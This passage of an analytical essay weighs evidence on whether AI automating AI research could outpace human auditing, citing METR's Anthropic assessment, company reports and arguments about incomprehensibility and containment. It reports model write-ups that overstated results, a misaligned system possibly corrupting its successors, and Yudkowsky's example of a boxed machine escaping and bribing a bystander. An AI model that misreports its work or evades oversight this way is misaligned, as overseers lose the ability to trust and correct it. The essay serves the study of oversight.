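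The λ of 1.40 is an odd input, because Jones's λ represents wasted effort and is supposed to be at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β falls so that *r* stays the same, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but the speed depends on more than *r*.

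The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. For language models, *r* has a 90% chance of being between 1.1 and 3.2, given the model and data. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, which both include values where progress fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, so they missed ideas that came from other fields. For example, language models commonly use a technique called residual connections, which owes much to work on computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training and treat a brilliant AI researcher as equivalent to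 some number of mediocre ones.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without counting papers. They estimated how fast OpenAI's staff and compute had grown, gave compute two-thirds of the weight, and compared the result with the growth in software efficiency, which gave an *r* of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and used a value of 1. Neither value is above the threshold, whereas the paper counts suggest that *r* is comfortably above it. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Parker Whitfill worked on both.

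Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop could already sustain itself before full automation. They measured capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. With returns of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and their rough estimate of the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents is 9%. The gain appears to be growing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since measured the acceleration at one company directly.)

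Even precise measurements might not settle whether growth will run away. Ord points out that growth can look faster than exponential on one scale but not on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Runaway growth also depends on how the returns change as AI keeps improving, and researchers can only measure the returns so far.

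### Compute for experiments

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea will work until they test it, and testing it requires computer chips. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which extra thinking always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, growth in labour alone has only a third of the effect. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain runaway growth. In a worse case, extra thinking doesn't help at all without more compute, just as extra drivers don't help once every taxi has one.

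Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closest to the truth. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies readily switch from people to chips as chips get cheaper, one can probably replace the other. Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing compute, and an explosion is possible if *r* is greater than 1. If it is below 1, compute limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

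The same data gave two opposite answers, depending on how compute was measured. Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means thinking replaces compute easily. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave about −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean thinking cannot replace experiments at all. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive as frontier models quickly grew.

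The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant, the elasticity would not change, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

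Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains the most detailed reply to the objection. It begins with a calculation that favours the sceptics, based on economists' estimates of how easily labour and machines replace each other in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could never make software progress more than about six times as fast as today. Somewhat easier substitution would raise the limit to about 30 times.

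Forethought considers the lower ceiling implausible. An unlimited number of researchers could design better experiments, abandon failing ones early and learn more from small tests, savings that a washing-machine factory can't make. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these grow as fast as the efficiency gains. But the world's capacity for experiments of that size has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

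That is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that researchers could get by with small experiments alone, since laboratories also had far more compute in total each year. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck, defined as software progress alone being worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Ho and Whitfill want companies to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover, which would test the question far more directly.

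### Data and hard-to-automate tasks

Models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the internet's supply of text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. But models can learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Results in AI research can often be checked this way, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the new version learns faster. In fields such as biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

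An explosion could therefore be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could speed up their own improvement while the broad ones lag far behind. This matters for premise 4 because a system could become superhuman at making training more efficient without learning much about people.

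Tasks that AI cannot do could also limit the gains from those it can. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each uses half the computing power, reducing that one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. The laboratory would see a "growth spurt" that looked like the start of runaway growth but then ended.

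However, AI may learn to do the remaining tasks before they become a serious obstacle. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough. Their model includes hardware and the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. But this does not show that automation will spread fast enough, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

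### The length of a training run

Large training runs can take three months or more, about the same as the floor in the example above. AI researchers could use that time to plan the next model, but they could not learn from the finished model until the run ended.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways round this. A company can keep improving one model through further training and better tools instead of starting again. It can also use more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability with less training. But a company whose training becomes four times as efficient can either build the same model in a quarter of the time or spend the original time on a much better one, and only the first option shortens the generation time. Nobody has direct evidence of how far either workaround can go.

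Some research also has to happen in order, as Liang argued about insights. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not produce infinite software progress in five minutes, though Jones's equation implies they could. Economists tested that equation on economies growing by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would increase the research workforce many times over in a few years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this case against the usual forecasting method, which predicts an explosion if software has historically improved faster than the research effort behind it. That method can correctly predict the eventual direction of growth but put the explosion much too early.

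There is a plausible reply to each friction, but most of the replies depend on things nobody has measured. Cunningham and Whitfill (METR, 2026) find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Premise 2 is therefore a serious possibility, but far from the certainty Good took it to be.

### How fast is too fast to follow?

Premise 3 requires only that progress be faster than people can study each generation, so a constant speed-up could be enough, without a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and never accelerates it further, which would bring a decade of progress each year. Even a sixfold speed-up, the ceiling that sceptics of an explosion derive from manufacturing, would bring six years of progress each year.

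Suppose a team of auditors needs six months to study each new model, and models arrive on the schedule with the three-month floor. The auditors keep up with the first two models, finish the third late, and then fall steadily further behind. After five years they are studying the eighth model while the company is using the thirteenth. They could skip to the newest model each time, but the company would build two more before they finished.

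Skipping generations during audits is risky because, as Ord's discussion of risks makes clear, an AI system with the wrong goals might deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A successor does not automatically inherit its builder's goals, but a builder could try to pass them on, and the auditors might skip the generation in which it did.

The size of the step from one model to the next also matters. If research becomes ten times as fast but companies still release one model a year, auditors have as much time per model as before, but each model is ahead of the last by ten years of progress at the old pace. What auditors learned from the previous model may be of little use. Ord worries that society would also lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrive.

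The amount of research to check could grow just as much. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate around 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human researcher a day. Once AI reaches expert level at similar running costs, that compute could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. If OpenAI devoted all of this compute to research, about 65 million people would have to read eight hours a day to keep up with the output.

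More auditors could check more of the research, but they would also need to understand it. Chan and colleagues expect this to become harder as people do less of the research themselves, because people would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them.

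## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

Most calculations of an intelligence explosion begin when AI takes over all AI research. No company has reached that point, but several now publish figures on how close they are. The figures are easy to misread because Premise 2 is about how fast models improve, and a company can write far more code, or have employees who feel far more productive, without speeding up that improvement.

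### What the companies report

AI has taken over more of the engineering than of any other part of AI research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI systems now write much of the code and increasingly test and check it, which speeds up everyone who works on AI. His main evidence is METR's estimate of the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026.

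In August, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But Anthropic estimates that AI leads only about 26% of its research and development, Scribner reported.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents were running for about 25 hours for every eight hours that OpenAI's research staff worked.

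Epoch AI has divided the research of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI used the same scheme to sort what its agents wrote. Code for research and infrastructure was the biggest category at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown since. Very little of the output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

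OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. That average includes a 79% success rate on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% on those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

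The 46% covers only work that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers presumably hand over what they expect an agent to manage. As agents get better, researchers may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

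Spending has risen even faster than success. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI would be unlikely to pay for this if the agents were useless, but it also has more compute than before. It acknowledges that the extra compute complicates another sign of progress, a record number of experiments per researcher.

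Google has not reported anything comparable. Its safety framework has one threshold for AI that automates AI research and another for AI that accelerates it, and the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30% chance of a reported crossing by late 2027.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can check very little of this. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although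 Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were not very sure of the number and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

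That interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

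The comparison has two further problems. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster, and its models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each one from the day most employees could use it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once the newer internal models are added.

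METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that AI made it possible to try far more ideas, because people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

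People are still involved in AI research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, arguing that the material could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa quotes, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

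METR's conclusion may still be right, but the public has weaker evidence for it than METR had. The published data are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but they give little reason to settle on a factor of two.

A twofold speedup in AI progress can trigger a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

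The public version of the August risk report said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

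Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Anthropic has therefore declared that it expects AI to double its pace, not that AI has already done so.

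### Problems with a score and problems without one

AI agents can already beat human researchers at some research problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

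However, people had already done part of the research by noticing each fault and finding a way to measure it. That let the agents try one method after another and see which lowered the measurement. This research is useful, and laboratories have plenty of similar problems. Agents also have their greatest advantage on these problems, because they don't tire.

Being able to measure their results doesn't always let AI systems match human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars and measure the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so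 their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one. The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved and would have misled a supervisor who read nothing else.

Much of research is open-ended and has no score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI systems as researchers miss this part because they use narrow tasks with checkable answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried to test open-ended research directly. They gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

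Two papers are a very small sample. Authors grading answers to their own question may also prefer their own approach, although few people are better placed to spot a bad answer. But the agents finished the engineering and not the research, and I find that difference hard to explain by grader bias.

Choosing what to work on takes judgement, and models are poor at that too. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model may have had little real ability. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored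 below it. Those models were better than their predecessors at many other things, which suggests that research judgement doesn't automatically improve with other abilities.

### Is the loop about to close?

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. If people supply the judgement and agents do the resulting work, a company can speed up a great deal before any of its models can run a research project alone.

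Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the change inside Anthropic must be much larger than a factor of two. Capability depends on both software and training compute. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If compute still supplies one, software has to supply three to double the total from two units to four. Software progress itself depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

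Cotra assumes that software progress is two to three times as fast as before, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar average, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both numbers are uncertain, so their agreement is weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Cotra's ten depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of one-third, which Ho and Whitfill considered, the same reasoning gives 8 to 27 times before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

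Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

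These forecasts extend a trend that is about a year old. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research effort, and estimates of those returns range from below 1 to above 1. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Evidence from TASTE and from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that these tasks are likely to include choosing questions and recognising good answers. Salvaggio's question about the "self" applies most strongly here, because the people who choose are part of the loop, and a tenfold speedup in coding doesn't make their judgement ten times faster.

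A finding from 2025 that AI was not speeding up research may have been correct at the time and still be weak evidence about the end of 2026. METR's best-known trial, which used data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt with newer tools. So many developers refused to work without AI that the new data became unreliable, and probably understated how much AI helped. Forecasters who knew the field well also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

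The same caution applies to researchers' opinions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see unreleased systems that academics don't but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

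Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use. Anthropic was already using unreleased models internally while METR was there. METR studied those models through records and interviews but did not try them itself.

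## Could an AI become impossible in principle for humans to understand?

Premise 3 is that people would lose the ability to follow or audit an AI system once it had improved itself quickly for a while. More time, more readers or better tools would overcome most of the obstacles described so far, but some writers claim to prove that no amount of such help would be enough.

### Five obstacles to understanding

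A system can exceed human comprehension in at least five ways, which have different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | Would more time help? | Would tools help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much output | 1,000 agents that write without a break | Yes, and so would more readers | Yes, such as automatic tests |
| Too fast | A program that acts before anyone can object | Yes, if it can wait for approval | Yes, such as a log to study afterwards |
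| Too large to hold in mind | A decision that depends on billions of weights | Only if people can break it into parts | Yes, if they help to find the parts |
| Concepts that people lack | An air conditioner, to someone in the 11th century | Yes, if people can learn the concepts | Perhaps |
| Beyond any human mind | None known | No | No |

Size is a harder problem than volume or speed, because a person can read every part of something, such as a model's weights, without understanding it. People usually understand a large thing by dividing it into pieces small enough to hold in mind. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) speculates that some strategies cannot be divided this way, so people could check that a strategy had worked but never understand how. Its main example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first dismissed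 the move as a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. Because people caught up, the example is poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses the example of an air conditioner. Someone trying to cool a house in the 11th century would understand how running river water over its surfaces could help, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. A modern teacher could teach them the physics they lacked.

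*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) considers a more troubling possibility, that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the possible distinctions between a model's internal states outnumber all the descriptions anyone could write. This is true of an idealised network, but it is also true of sets of whole numbers, and that doesn't prevent people from doing arithmetic. They accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for.

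More usefully, they argue that researchers can find and change a representation without being able to say what it means. In one experiment they cite, researchers located a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it increased refusals. The same method could work on a pattern that nobody can interpret. An auditor might learn that some pattern comes before harmful actions and block the pattern, but would first have to find out where to look.

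### Knowing who will win without knowing how

People can know quite a lot about a mind stronger than their own. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* takes its name from Vernor Vinge. An editor once told Vinge that no one, including him, could write a story about the first superhuman mind. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves, but they could reasonably expect it to win.

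You can be sure that a chess program like Deep Blue will beat you and still be unsure of every move it will make. Suppose that before each turn you write down the odds of every move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

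This creates a problem for oversight. A system's best ideas and its harmful ones can both look strange, so a supervisor who approves only the actions that look good will block both, while one who allows strange actions can't tell which ones are harmful. The alternative is to judge the system by its design and by what it is trying to do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point about an AI system that builds a smarter successor. The system has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

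Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Nobody writes a language model's goals by hand, so an auditor has to infer them from its training, behaviour and internal activity. If the auditor infers the wrong goal, they will also forecast the wrong outcome, and the error will be worse the more skilled the system is.

Vingean uncertainty disappears in very simple games. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A company might therefore try to restrict a powerful system to a narrow task where people know all the possible moves. Yudkowsky warns that this works only while the system stays inside the game. His example is a machine that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

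### Can an explanation be both accurate and comprehensible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an advanced AI system could not explain some of its decisions in a way that was both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He claims that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of those decisions.

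A neural network might decide whether to approve a mortgage by combining a hundred facts about the applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, but the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. An explanation based on the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

That is true of only some decisions. If the applicant's income is so low that the network would refuse the loan whatever the other 99 facts were, an explanation that mentions only income is short and accurate.

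Yampolskiy's more general argument treats an explanation as a compressed version of the computation behind a decision. No method can shorten every message without losing information. For example, there are eight possible messages of three bits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty message, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter version of its own. Some decisions must therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the computation itself. The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone cares about these decisions. A system that makes good decisions presumably does so by exploiting patterns, which also make compression possible.

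A system could also restrict itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that it would then miss the best decisions, which could affect safety. That would be a drawback of understandable AI, but it doesn't show that understandable AI is impossible.

He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. This is his weakest argument. He admits that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions mean, and once a computer has made a decision, a record of its computation proves that the program leads to that decision.

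One of Yampolskiy's own examples suggests that people could verify some of an AI's decisions without understanding how it made them. A chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is accurate, a strong player could follow it, and it proves that the move was right, but it doesn't describe how the program found the move. A chess player wouldn't need to know that, but an auditor may, because a system with a hidden aim can do the right thing for a bad reason.

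Yampolskiy also compares people to simple computing machines with too little memory to recognise certain patterns. He concedes, however, that people would be in the same class as a superintelligence "given infinite time". The comparison therefore supports the claim that size and speed are obstacles to human understanding, but leaves open whether anything is permanently beyond it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much certainty to demand. Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. No human employee could meet that standard either, since people can't accurately explain how they recognise a face. Someone willing to accept strong but incomplete evidence can still expect audits to be useful, even while granting that some decisions have no perfect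 explanation. But incomplete explanations carry a risk of their own, because fluent language can make an invalid argument persuasive, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns.

### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the theory of computation to make another impossibility argument, that no program could reliably decide whether a superintelligence would harm people. A journal published a version of the argument in 2021.

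The argument starts from the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Now suppose that someone has a perfect checker for harm. Take any program that might or might not stop, and write a new program with two steps:

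1. Run the uncertain program in isolation from the outside world.
2. If it stops, harm people.

A program can be written to run a second program, which may never stop, and to harm people if and only if the second one stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input.

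The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A program that prints the date and stops clearly will not hurt people. Engineers use formal verification to prove useful properties of particular programs, including some that schedule trains. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can check every possible AI system. They propose building systems only from operations already proved safe, so that the whole system is safe by construction.

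Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But people can write simple programs in a general-purpose language too. A more serious difficulty is that today's most capable systems are trained, and nobody knows how to build anything comparable from formally verified parts. Checking a trained network can also take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to stay fast as the networks grow.

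Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a checker can still do. An AI system submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each one may run. Suppose the only rule is never to open a certain safe. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no amount of watching can clear every harmless program. One of his example programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true.

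A time limit removes the logical obstacle, because the gatekeeper can test each program for the whole time allowed. For some programs, though, no reliable check is much faster than this full-length test.

The gatekeeper can also refuse every program it cannot clear, but *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that it will then refuse some harmless ones. For example, a program could check the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and misbehave only if it is cleared. An accurate gatekeeper can never clear this program, so the program never misbehaves. Refusing it loses the use of a harmless program but puts nobody in danger.

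Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but a superintelligence could be the adversary. In that case, the gatekeeper could require a proof that each program is safe.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A weak gatekeeper can demand a proof from a strong system because one can be much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes a few seconds.

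A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. A small, well-understood program can therefore confirm proofs that are too long for anyone to read, including those that AI systems now write. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, which is useful if the author may be untrustworthy.

People still have to understand the statement a proof establishes, because checking the proof shows that the statement follows from the assumptions, but not that it is the statement people needed. For example, one of Pérez-Acle's simplified rules requires a program to answer every customer eventually but sets no standard for the answers, so a program that says "no" to everyone complies.

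Another rule requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. The rule doesn't cover timing, so the program could publish immediately if it held one secret and wait an hour if it held the other. A correct proof would show that the program follows the rule, even though anyone who timed the report could work out the secret.

A requirement such as "this advice is honest" is far harder to state formally. And when a plan's effects take decades to appear, checking the plan may be no easier than finding it. The argument that checking is easier than finding therefore answers premise 3 well in mathematics and parts of programming, but much less well for advice or long-term plans.

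### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans can eventually understand anything that can be explained. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

Deutsch's argument, which he also makes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, has two parts. The first is that the brain's hardware can in principle run any program that a computer can, so its only limits are speed and memory. People can extend both with tools, from pencil and paper to computers. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

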